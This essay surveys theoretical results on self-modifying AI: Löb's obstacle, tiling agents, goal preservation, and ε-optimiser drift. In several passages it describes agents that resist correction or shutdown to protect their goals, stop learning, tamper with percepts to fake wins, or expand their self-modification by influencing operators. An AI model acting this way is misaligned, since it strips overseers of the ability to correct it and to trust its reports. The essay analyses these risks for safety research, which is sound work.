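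Suppose an infusion pump uses a predictor to check whether the next dose would endanger the patient, and shuts the valve whenever it predicts danger. An engineer can prove that if the predictions are correct, the patient never receives a dangerous dose. The proof only has to cover the few lines of code that connect the predictor to the valve, so it works even if the predictor is too complex for anyone to prove anything about its accuracy.

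Such a proof gives no protection if the predictor is worse than assumed, and a mediocre predictor may well kill the patient. So the engineer needs either test results that support the assumption or a second safeguard that works without it, such as the cap on the pump's rate. An engineer who relies on the cap doesn't have to prove that the pump's software is powerful, so Legg's theorem is not an obstacle.

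### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, apply Gödel's idea to the problems an AI can solve. Their definitions are strict:

- An AI system receives a problem and either answers it or says "don't know".
- The system is safe if it never makes a false claim.
- Trust is the assumption that the system is safe, whether people base this on a proof, on tests or on both.
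- The system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI. One of their proofs uses the task of telling whether a program halts on every input. Let A be the AI system, and assume for now that A involves no randomness and always gives a reply. The proof constructs a program, which we can call the contrarian, that works as follows:

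1. It gives A the contrarian's own code and asks whether this program always halts. (There is a standard technique for writing programs that can refer to their own code.)
2. If A replies "it always halts", the contrarian enters an endless loop.
3. If A gives any other reply, the contrarian returns 0 and stops.

If A replied "it always halts", the contrarian would run forever and A would have made a false claim. A safe system therefore never gives this reply, so the contrarian always reaches step 3 and halts. People who trust A can follow this reasoning, which gives them a short proof that the contrarian halts. A cannot give the correct answer, so by definition it is not an AGI.

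The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. In this version, the contrarian receives a program P and a record of A's run on P. If the record is valid and A's verdict is that P always halts, the contrarian runs P on the same input and returns a different result. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is safe, every program with this verdict does halt, so the contrarian always halts too. But if A gave this verdict on the contrarian, one could feed the contrarian its own code and the record of that run, and it would have to return a result different from its own. This is a contradiction, so a safe A never gives the verdict that the contrarian always halts.

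The same argument works for finite problems. Another contrarian calls A to find out whether it will still be running after T steps, and stops at once if A answers yes. A safe system cannot answer yes until almost T steps have passed, because an earlier yes would make the contrarian stop before step T, and the answer would be false. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the contrarian will still be running after T steps, even if T is 10^30. Panigrahy and Sharan use this to show that a safe, trusted system must also take a very long time over some route-finding problems on finite networks, although a human can solve them with a short proof.

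### What the definitions contribute

In the new theorem, humans do not need to be cleverer than A to solve these problems. They can use the premise that A is safe. A could follow the same reasoning, but the conclusion would become false if A announced it. Similarly, however intelligent Ann is, she can never truthfully say "Ann will never say this sentence", but Ben can, provided Ann never says it. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds surpass all machines.

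A human expert would fail the test in the same way, and so would lack general intelligence by these definitions. Suppose Ann is a mathematician whose colleagues know she never makes a mistake. A programmer could write a contrarian that sends its question to Ann and does the opposite of what she says. Her colleagues could prove that the contrarian halts, but if she said so, she would be wrong.

The theorem also depends on trust, meaning the assumption that A is safe. Without that assumption, nobody has a proof that the contrarian halts, so A's failure to answer no longer counts against it. The theorem therefore allows for a safe AGI, as long as people don't trust it. Such a system would cease to be an AGI when people began to trust it, even if its code stayed the same.

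Training A to solve its own contrarian does not help, because the retrained version has a new contrarian, just as adding G to Gödel's system produces a new unprovable statement. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their result concerns the worst case and that a system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems with general abilities may encounter programs that call on the same AI. This is plausible for a self-improving AI, which may have to judge a successor that uses the same methods of judgement. But a safe system that outputs "don't know" about a successor can keep its present version.

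Never making a false claim is also very different from being friendly. A machine that answers "don't know" to everything is safe by this definition, and so is one that correctly tells a poisoner the lethal dose. An AI that usually gives good medical advice could be friendly even if it sometimes misjudges a contrived program. False claims do matter when an AI certifies software for a pump or an aircraft, and Panigrahy and Sharan reasonably argue that even small error rates may be intolerable in critical uses. Even then, the harm depends on which claims are false and what people do with them.

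They also consider a weaker form of safety that allows some errors. If the system outputs "halts" with some positive probability, the program's actual probability of halting must be within 0.25 of that figure, and the same goes for "does not halt". For every such system that always finishes its own calculations, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but for which the system always outputs "don't know". These probabilities describe whether programs halt, so they don't give a value for ε, the minimum risk of unfriendliness in the universal claim. Legg's theorem doesn't give one either, because it applies equally to a predictor that displays its guesses on a screen in an empty room and one that steers a missile.

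## Löb's theorem and the agent that must trust its successor

A self-improving AI could refuse every change that it has not proved to be an improvement. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that follows this rule. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes it hard for a system that acts only on proofs to approve a successor that works the same way.

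### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and may be quite bad at it. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's complete initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them, and the machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that:

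expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of keeping the old one

The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Suppose a machine gets a reward each time it presses a lever, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing.

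Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. Keeping the old program includes continuing the search, so its expected utility already accounts for every rewrite the machine might find later. He assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. The theorem also takes the utility function as given, so if the designers left human interests out of it, proved improvements will not add them.

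Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that in some contrived environments it will never prove one. This does not worry him, because if a rewrite has no proof, "then humans cannot do much either". But people who trust the machine's axioms can use that trust as a premise in their own proofs, and Löb's theorem prevents the machine from doing the same. (The section on automated checks explains why a check that demands proofs misses infinitely many improvements.)

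### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal proof system that covers basic arithmetic, and let S be any statement that F can express. Löb's theorem is:

If F proves "if F proves S, then S", then F proves S.

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose F proves "if F proves S, then S". Add the negation of S to F as a new axiom and call the larger system F*. Since F* proves that S is false, it also proves that F does not prove S. But F proves S exactly when F* is inconsistent, because deriving a contradiction from the negation of S proves S. So F* has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this, so F* is inconsistent, which means that F proves S.

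By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this system proves S, then S" only for statements S that it already proves. A system that proved this seemingly harmless claim for every S would therefore also prove every S, including "0 = 1".

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-improving AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent built to it accepts successors with the same properties, so the design repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor.

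Suppose the controller of an infusion pump gives a dose only after proving in F that the dose is safe for the patient. F includes axioms about the human body, and we assume that everything it proves is true. The controller, A, could hand over to B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs ten times faster. A will install B only if F proves that every dose B gives will be safe. The obvious argument has three steps:

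1. B gives a dose only if F proves that the dose is safe.
2. Whatever F proves is true.
3. Therefore every dose that B gives is safe.

A can establish step 1 by examining B's code, but F cannot prove step 2. For any particular dose, F can prove "if F proves that this dose is safe, then it is safe" only if F already proves that the dose is safe. The argument would fail even if B were an exact copy of A.

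Having A work out in advance which doses B will give, and prove each one safe, would defeat the purpose of building a better successor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that if an agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Engineers could verify with present methods that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, and Soares and Fallenstein contrast this drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. An agent must judge a successor of the second kind by general arguments about how it reasons, and step 2 is the most natural such argument.

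Designers also cannot give A a new axiom stating that everything A proves, even using this axiom, is true. By Löb's theorem, A would then prove that every dose is safe, including lethal ones, and would approve any successor.

The same difficulty affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the effort. But faster searching helps only if the rewrites it leads to are real improvements, and the natural reason to believe they are is that the machine proves each one first, which is step 2 again. Schmidhuber correctly notes that proving a rewrite beneficial automatically covers all the later rewrites that follow from it, but this also makes the proof harder to find, since the machine has to prove something about all of them.

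### Successors with weaker systems

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let F₀ be the original system, and build three stronger ones:

- F₁ is F₀ plus the axioms "whatever F₀ proves is true".
- F₂ is F₁ plus the axioms "whatever F₁ proves is true".
- F₃ is F₂ plus the axioms "whatever F₂ proves is true".

The first pump controller uses F₃. It can approve a second controller that uses F₂, because step 2 of the argument is now an axiom of F₃. The second can approve a third that uses F₁, and the third can approve a fourth that uses F₀. The chain ends there, after three handovers. The fourth controller can keep giving doses, but it has no axiom about the truth of any system, so it cannot approve a successor that relies on F₀.

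Engineers can make the chain much longer by starting with, for example, the billionth system in the series. Because the axioms follow a simple pattern, a short program can generate them all. A system that contains every F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on would let the first controller choose any number of further handovers, but once chosen, that number falls by one with each handover. The chain could therefore outlast any real pump. The arrangement is still odd for a self-improving AI, since every version can prove less than the one before it.

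Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found what looked like a way for an agent to approve successors forever. It uses an endless series of consistent theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. Benja Fallenstein reports in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are unsound, which means that they prove some false statements. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that every theory in any such series proves some statement that is false of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

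### The procrastination paradox

In practice, an agent with a theory of this kind may put off a task forever. Take the boiler controller again, and suppose that it goes on replacing its code every night for all eternity. Someone has to test the safety valve once, and it does not matter when. Each night's controller follows the rule that it tests the valve unless it can prove that a later controller will. Tonight's controller can reason as follows:

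1. Tomorrow's controller will either test the valve or prove that a later one will.
2. Whatever tomorrow's controller proves is true.
3. So a later controller will test the valve, and there is no need to do it tonight.

Every controller reasons the same way, so none of them ever tests the valve, and all of them have proved something false. They fail because each trusts the next too much, whereas the agent in the pump example trusted its successor too little to hand over. The controllers' goal never changes, so this failure involves no value drift.

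The paradox depends on the chain having no end. If the owners scrap the boiler after 10,000 nights, the last controller has no successor and must do the test itself. A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, makes this point about finite chains in general and doubts that a task could be handed on forever in real life. Discounting also helps avoid the paradox. If the controllers' utility function has a discount factor of 0.99 per night, a test tonight is worth 1 and a test tomorrow 0.99, so the first controller tests the valve at once.

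Fallenstein replaced the unsound series with an endless series of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, but not that everything the next proves is true. This is enough for guarantees that something will never happen. Suppose a consistent theory proves that a fully specified controller and its successors will never raise the pressure above the danger level. If they were going to do so at some step, the theory could show it by a finite calculation up to that step, and would then contradict itself. Since the theory is consistent, the guarantee is true.

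No finite calculation can refute "a later controller will test the valve" in this way, because there are always more nights to come. Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is therefore not enough to trust its claims that something will eventually happen. The result is still fairly encouraging about risk because, at least in an idealised setting, a guarantee that something unsafe will never happen can pass down an endless line of successors without their theories becoming unsound.

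### Probabilities instead of proofs

Real agents are rarely certain of anything, so a theory of trust may not need proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, a weather forecaster can expect nine out of ten of her future "90 per cent" forecasts to come true without having to believe any particular forecast now.

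But probabilities also lead to paradoxes. One comes from a sentence L that reads "the probability of L is less than 1". An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could not assign any probability to L. If it gave L a probability below 1, it would see that L is true and raise the probability to 1, but then it would see that L is false.

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz found a way out in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They proved that there is a consistent way of assigning probabilities to sentences, including sentences about the assignment itself, that satisfies this principle for all numbers a and b:

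if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

The agent is certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but it need not know them exactly. It gives L a probability of 1 and is sure that this probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but it also believes that the probability is slightly below 1. This small error removes the contradiction. Demski and colleagues note that no feasible computation can produce these probabilities, and Soares and Fallenstein add that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

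In 2015 Fallenstein and Soares published another report, *Vingean Reflection*, on how an agent can reason reliably about a smarter successor without predicting each of its actions. The term refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New report* (2015), presents the subject as one part of making sure that an "intelligence explosion" serves human interests. Vingean reflection is mainly a test that a solution has to pass. Soares and Fallenstein think formal logic is a good place to start, even if later agents rely on probabilities, because engineers already use it when they need very high confidence, as in autopilot software. By their own account, the toy models had led only to partial solutions.

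*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, deals with uncertainty about mathematical facts that an agent has not had time to work out. Philosophers often use bets to justify the laws of probability. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it stays dry, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A rational agent should not accept both bets. But a bookmaker who has computed the trillionth digit of π can always win money from someone who has not, and this does not make the loser irrational. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no bookmaker can exploit the agent's beliefs using a strategy that is, roughly, simple to describe and quick to compute.

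Demski and colleagues value this framework because agents that meet the requirement also reason well about their own beliefs. It is not yet enough for a theory of successors. The agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to think, and the framework does not yet support a suitable version of the decision rule that Demski and colleagues use in their theorems.

### Agents that have no wish to change

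That rule is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at the start. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification if only its outward behaviour affects the results, because another policy produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself and then act exactly as the rewired robot would have.

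They find this theorem unsatisfying, because an agent that settles all its actions in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses one response at a time and does not know what it will choose later. Suppose a modification, m, would force the response r to some later observation. The proof compares four options, each worth at least as much as the one before:

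1. Carry out m.
2. Only pretend to carry out m, and give the response r later anyway.
3. Pretend, and leave the later response to the agent's usual way of deciding.
4. Take the best action now that involves no self-modification, and decide later in the usual way.

So m is never strictly better than leaving the program alone. The step from option 2 to option 3 needs the strongest assumption, that the agent rates its own future choice at least as highly as the best response it can now identify. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

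Demski and colleagues also have to assume that the agent's choices do not work against each other. For example, an agent might have to choose between a red and a green button twice, receiving $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red and end up with $5. It would gain by rewriting itself to plan both choices together. In addition, each modification may change only one response and may not trigger further modifications, which rules out recursive self-improvement. Demski and colleagues call the restrictions "obviously severe" and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

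Another reason these theorems have little bearing on self-improving AI is that their agents can already find the action with the highest expected utility, so they would gain nothing from better code. An AI usually rewrites itself because its computing power is limited and the new code finds better actions or finds them sooner. The theorems show that ideal agents have no motive to change, but they do not show whether a limited agent will choose its changes well.

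*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes the chess-move assumption. If the agent underrates its future choice by at most δ (delta), then no modification looks more than δ better than leaving the program alone. This error disappears in the long run only if the agent learns to judge its future choices better and the error shrinks for every modification on offer. The new proof does not guarantee that this will happen.

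### When does refusal become drift?

Löb's theorem does not provide the minimum risk ε that the universal claim requires. If controller A cannot prove that B is safe, A keeps its own code. A may be slower than it could have been, and patients may suffer as a result, but its goals do not change. An AI that rejects every successor is no longer much of a self-improving AI, and there is no risk that its goals will drift through self-modification.

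Drift becomes possible when an agent that cannot find a proof accepts weaker evidence. Developers who want improvements have a strong motive to allow this. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that builders of practical self-improving systems have abandoned the Gödel machine's proofs in favour of statistical estimates and test scores. One system, STOP, rewrites its own supporting code and evaluates the changes only by their scores on external benchmarks. A version that performs better but has worse goals can pass such a test. How often this happens depends on the benchmark and the rewrites, and Löb's theorem has no bearing on either.

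A third option is to leave the checker alone and improve everything else. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, would be more excited about work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, as long as the rest of the AI can still become very powerful. The infusion pump with a self-rewriting planner behind a fixed cap on the rate already works this way. A fixed proof checker could replace the cap and allow a dose only if the planner supplies a valid proof in F that the dose is safe. The pump doesn't have to prove that F is sound, but its designers have to believe it. If they are right, every dose is safe no matter how often the planner changes. If F's axioms about the human body are wrong, however, the checker can accept a valid proof that a fatal dose is safe, and the pump cannot correct the axioms.

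## When a self-modifying agent keeps its goals: perfect and imperfect optimisers

An agent that installs successors without a proof may still have a strong reason to keep its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will protect its utility function, because a successor with other goals would serve the present ones badly. If he is right, self-improvement tends to preserve goals. Of two later mathematical papers, one proves his argument for agents that always make the best choice, and the other shows how it can fail for agents that make small mistakes.

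### Why an agent would protect its goals

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of the argument, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play as much chess as possible. Suppose it plays 100 games a day (the numbers here are only illustrative), and someone tries to change its utility function so that it also values checkers. After the change, it would play 60 games of chess and 40 of checkers. The robot compares the two futures using its current utility function, which counts only chess. Since 60 is less than 100, it resists the change, even though the changed robot would not object to it.

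In a talk about his paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why a self-modifying system needs to protect its goals. A subtle change of goal spoils everything the system does afterwards, just as a faster algorithm improves it. A system that can foresee this will study itself closely before changing anything. It will also write down its goals explicitly, so that later versions have a record of what their changes should serve. Without such care, a book-loving agent might follow an arsonist's suggestion and end up with the goal of burning books.

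Omohundro allowed for three exceptions, which arise because a utility function is stored somewhere in the physical world. An agent with the odd goal of maximising the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero would do best to change the function. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. Omohundro found the third exception the most interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. An agent can add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to its rivals. They then know that it will retaliate even when doing so leaves it worse off, so they are less likely to attack.

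*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds cases in which an agent gives up part of its goals to save the rest. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might prefer a partial change of goals to destruction. Omohundro considers such situations rare, but a self-improving AI with powerful competitors could well face one. Its goals would then change because, judged by its original goals, changing them was the best option available.

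The argument is informal, and Omohundro describes the drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". It also gives no assurance that the goals are good. The chess robot protects its utility function and resists being switched off because it would otherwise play less chess.

### A model of self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which agents the argument applies to. In their model, time passes in steps. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, meaning whatever it observes. It has a belief, which gives the probability of each percept after any history and action, and a utility function that scores each step between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ (gamma), the value of a whole run is:

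u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + ...

where u₁ is the score at step 1, and so on. The highest possible value is 1/(1−γ), which an agent gets by scoring 1 at every step. For γ = 0.99 this is 100.

Every action consists of what the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. To stay unchanged, the agent picks its current policy again. In a variant of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function, which determines its later behaviour.

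The agent can make practically any modification at any step. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but it strengthens a positive result, because an agent that refrains from harmful changes when all of them are available will also refrain when only a few are. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's utility function and belief depend only on what happens in the world, not on the modifications. The agent is therefore not penalised for rewriting itself, and if it keeps its goals, it does so only for Omohundro's reason.

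### Three ways to value the future

To decide on a modification, the agent has to estimate how good the future will be afterwards. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that do this differently:

- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it installs another.
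- A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface allows it to submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the AI scores 0.6 per step on average if it leaves its utility function alone. If it makes the change, it no longer has any reason to play well, and its average by the original utility function falls to 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the three agents expect the following values:

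| Agent | Without the change | With the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 10.5 | Refuses |

The realistic agent's 10.5 consists of 0.6 for the present step and 9.9 for all the later ones.

The hedonistic agent makes the change no matter how well it was playing, because the change guarantees a value of 1/(1−γ), the most any future can be worth. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. But it might equally well not mind being shut down.

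The ignorant agent has no reason to change itself or to avoid being changed, so it may damage itself by accident. Designers can easily build such an agent unintentionally, by giving it a model of the world in which its actions never affect the agent itself. A Mars rover with this model would not avoid driving into a rock and wrecking its own computer, as long as the wheels survived.

### The theorem about realistic agents

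For realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues prove the following:

If the first policy is optimal, then in every situation that actually comes up, each later policy's action is just as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have chosen.

To prove this, suppose that today's policy is optimal but installs a successor that will do worse than the original policy after some percept. After any other percept, the successor can at best equal the original, which is already optimal. Because the agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, the successor's expected value is strictly lower than the original's. Installing the original would therefore have been better, which contradicts the assumption that today's policy is optimal. So today's policy installs an optimal successor, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor.

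The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as faster code with the same behaviour. It does not cover situations that never come up, so a later policy may act terribly in them. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That is also true of ignorant agents, for whom harmful modifications look equally good. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers all optimal policies, so a realistic agent stays safe no matter how it breaks ties between them.

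Within the model, this refutes the universal claim. A realistic agent whose utility function perfectly captures human interests can rewrite itself at every step forever, with zero probability that doing so will turn it against those interests. The ability to self-modify therefore does not by itself make some risk unavoidable. A proof of the universal claim would have to use some feature of real systems that the model leaves out.

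Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the way it values the future already includes the true effects of each modification. The pump controller limited by Löb's theorem had to prove what its successor would do, whereas the realistic agent is given this information. Like the ideal agents of Demski and colleagues, it has nothing to gain from better code, so it is a self-improving AI only in a very weak sense.

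### A stable goal can be a bad one

The theorem holds even if the original utility function is wrong, because it evaluates everything by that function. Suppose the designers of an infusion pump score it by how quiet the patients are, and later notice that it sedates them too heavily. If the pump's AI is a realistic agent, it will try to prevent the designers from correcting the mistake, because lighter sedation would make the patients noisier and lower the pump's score under the original function.

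An agent that is supposed to learn its goals has a related problem. Designers might start with a rough utility function and intend the agent to refine it as it learns more about what people want. But each refinement makes the future worse as judged by the rough function. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. It may also remove a built-in habit of trying unfamiliar actions, since experiments usually lower its expected utility. It could then get stuck with a false picture of the world.

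The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its percepts. The chess AI would refuse to change its utility function, but it might still alter the program that runs the chessboard to report wins that never happened.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but dropped the assumption that the agent always makes the best choice. They call an agent an ε-optimiser in a given situation if the expected value of its choice is at most ε below the best possible. This ε is an amount of utility, unrelated to the minimum probability in the universal claim.

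Since each choice includes the choice of a successor, an ε-optimiser may install a successor that is slightly worse than the best one. Let δ be the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with what the original policy would have achieved from there. The largest possible δ follows in three steps:

1. Seen from step 1, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ, because the agent discounts it t−1 times.
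2. The agent's choice at step 1 costs at most ε, so γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε, which means that δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).
3. The loss also cannot be larger than the highest possible value, 1/(1−γ).

So the expected loss at step t is at most:

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and the limit on the loss starts at 0.001. The limit doubles about every 69 steps, reaching 0.15 at step 501, 23 at step 1,001 and 100 at step 1,147, by which point the agent may be achieving nothing.

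Tětek and colleagues show that losses can come very close to this limit. Their example has only two actions, worth 1 and 0. For the boiler controller that replaces its code every night, a night with safe pressure scores 1 and any other night scores 0. Each controller in a fixed series installs the next. The first 1,146 keep the pressure safe, but all the later ones drop the rule. Measured from night 1,147 or any later night, the loss is therefore 100. Discounted over 1,146 rounds to the first night, it is 0.000995, just below the permitted 0.001, so the first controller can start the series and still be an ε-optimiser.

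The second controller no longer stays within the limit, because the disaster is one night closer when measured from its own first night, and the loss is then 0.001005, slightly too much. Each controller in the series accepts a loss about 1 per cent larger than the previous one did, so after 1,146 such increases the accepted loss has grown from a thousandth to 100.

Greater accuracy does little to delay the collapse. An agent a thousand times more accurate, with an ε of one in a million, could still lose everything by step 1,834. The discount factor matters far more. With ε at 0.001 again, an agent with a γ of 0.9 could lose everything by step 89, while one with a γ of 0.999 could not do so before step 13,810. If the agent has a fixed number of steps and doesn't discount, the same derivation with γ = 1 limits the expected loss to ε at every step.

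If people care only about the discounted value at the start, they have lost just a thousandth and there is no problem. But designers may discount merely as a shortcut, because planning for the distant future takes too much computing. In that case, the people living near the boiler on night 1,147 care as much about its pressure as anyone did on the first night.

The formula limits the average loss over everything that might happen, but an unlucky agent can lose far more, and far sooner. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, the first percept has a one in 100,000 chance of being an alarm, and a successor throws away all later utility if the alarm sounds. With γ = 0.99 the later steps are worth 99, so the expected loss is 0.00099, and an ε-optimiser may install this successor. If the alarm does sound, the loss is nearly total from the second step.

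### Is self-modification to blame?

Tětek and colleagues conclude that an ε-optimiser that cannot modify itself avoids this decline. That is true if its decisions stay within ε of the best at every step. But a policy can depend on the date, so a controller that never changes its code could also keep the pressure safe for 1,146 nights and then stop. It would be an ε-optimiser on the first night by the same calculation.

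The damage in both cases occurs because the standard applies only at the start. Self-modification makes it easier for a system to fall below that standard later. A fixed program that searches for good actions may well be equally accurate every night, but a rewritten one may search less well. If the original controller would still be within ε of the best on night 1,147, reinstalling it would reduce the loss to ε or less. The loss would also never exceed ε if every controller in the series met the standard on its own first night.

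Setting ε = 0 gives a shorter proof of the theorem about realistic agents. This version holds with probability 1 ("almost surely"), whereas Everitt and colleagues stated the theorem for every sequence of percepts. The two versions are equivalent when there are finitely many possible percepts and the agent gives each a positive probability, as both papers assume.

### Mistakes about the goal or the world

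An agent can also make perfect choices based on slightly wrong information. Suppose its utility function is off by at most ε = 0.001 at any step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its estimate of a policy's value is off by at most 0.1. It may overrate the policy it chooses by 0.1 and underrate the best one by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 compared with the best policy, or 2ε/(1−γ) in general.

This loss does not grow with time, because the agent never installs a successor that is worse by its own utility function, and that function stays equally close to the correct one. For example, suppose one dose of a drug is worth 1 and another 0.998, but the agent's utility function assigns 0.999 to both. The agent may then choose the worse dose forever, losing 0.002 at each step. After discounting, its future losses add up to 0.2, whether counted from step 1 or step 1,147.

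In the comparison with the boiler, an error of 0.001 causes a loss of 100 in one case and 0.2 in the other. However, it is hard to specify a utility function that is within 0.001 of the correct one in every possible situation. A designer who overlooked just one important human interest would probably make a much larger error. The theorem shows that self-modification does not make a small error worse, but it gives no assurance that the initial error will be small.

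Losses that do not grow can still be large. If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.001, it can lose up to about 18 out of 100, because small errors about each step compound into large errors about the distant future. The wrong discount factor can be worse, wasting most of the future's value without any value drift. Suppose people discount by 0.999 per step, which makes the best possible future worth 1,000, but the agent discounts by 0.99. The agent can choose either 69 perfect steps followed by nothing, or 69 empty steps followed by perfect ones forever. It values both at about 50 and may choose the first, which is worth 67 at the correct discount factor, while the second is worth 933.

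### What the worst case assumes

Tětek and colleagues state that their results "do not imply that every such agent will actually perform this poorly". The boiler fails on night 1,147 because someone constructed a series of controllers to make it fail. A designer who wants a guarantee can use the formula to see which losses the definition of an ε-optimiser cannot exclude.

The result also depends on unlimited self-modification. The same limit on losses applies to an agent with fewer options, but its losses may never come close to that limit, because it may be unable to turn itself into the harmful successors. Tětek and colleagues think that an agent in a complex environment could often turn a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one over time, for instance by influencing its operators or exploiting its own bugs. They present this as an intuition that needs checking.

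The model also leaves out human correction. In the boiler example, inspectors who only watch the pressure would see 1,146 perfect nights and then an accident. To prevent it, they would have to find the problem by reading the code, and the controller would have to let them change it. A realistic agent would resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal that places no value on its own survival can be converted into one that accepts updates. If the world treats the original and converted agents alike, apart from the chance that their goals survive, the converted agent can act optimally by doing what the original would have done, except that it allows updates the original might have blocked. Such an agent would not obstruct the inspectors, but they would still have to find the fault.

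Finally, the model separates the agent from its environment, so only the agent's special self-modification actions can change its code. A real program runs on hardware that is part of the world, where a power surge, an operator or the program's own robot arm might alter it. Tětek and colleagues note that it may then be impossible to define what counts as a self-modification.

### From a worst case to a probability

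The formula is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with any probability of failure. It applies both to a boiler controller that reinstalls itself every night and never drops the pressure rule, and to one that tosses a fair coin on the first night and starts the fatal series if the coin lands heads. Both controllers count as ε-optimisers on the first night.

To calculate a risk, one would need to know how often an agent that makes small mistakes chooses a harmful successor over a harmless one. That depends on where its candidate successors come from and whether its mistakes tend in a particular direction. If they are as likely to improve its choices as to worsen them, the outcome may be very different from that of a series in which every mistake points the same way. (A later section works out how small risks accumulate over many modifications.)

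Tětek and colleagues partly analysed random mistakes about the goal. Suppose that each score in the agent's utility function is too high or too low by 0.001, with equal probability and independently of the others. In one environment, the expected loss is still 0.05, a quarter of the worst case, so randomness doesn't reduce the loss much there. They have no such result for mistakes in choosing, where the loss can grow, and they list a full probabilistic analysis as future work. They also suggest studying agents whose mistakes are tiny on average but occasionally large, which is probably more realistic than a strict limit on the size of each mistake.

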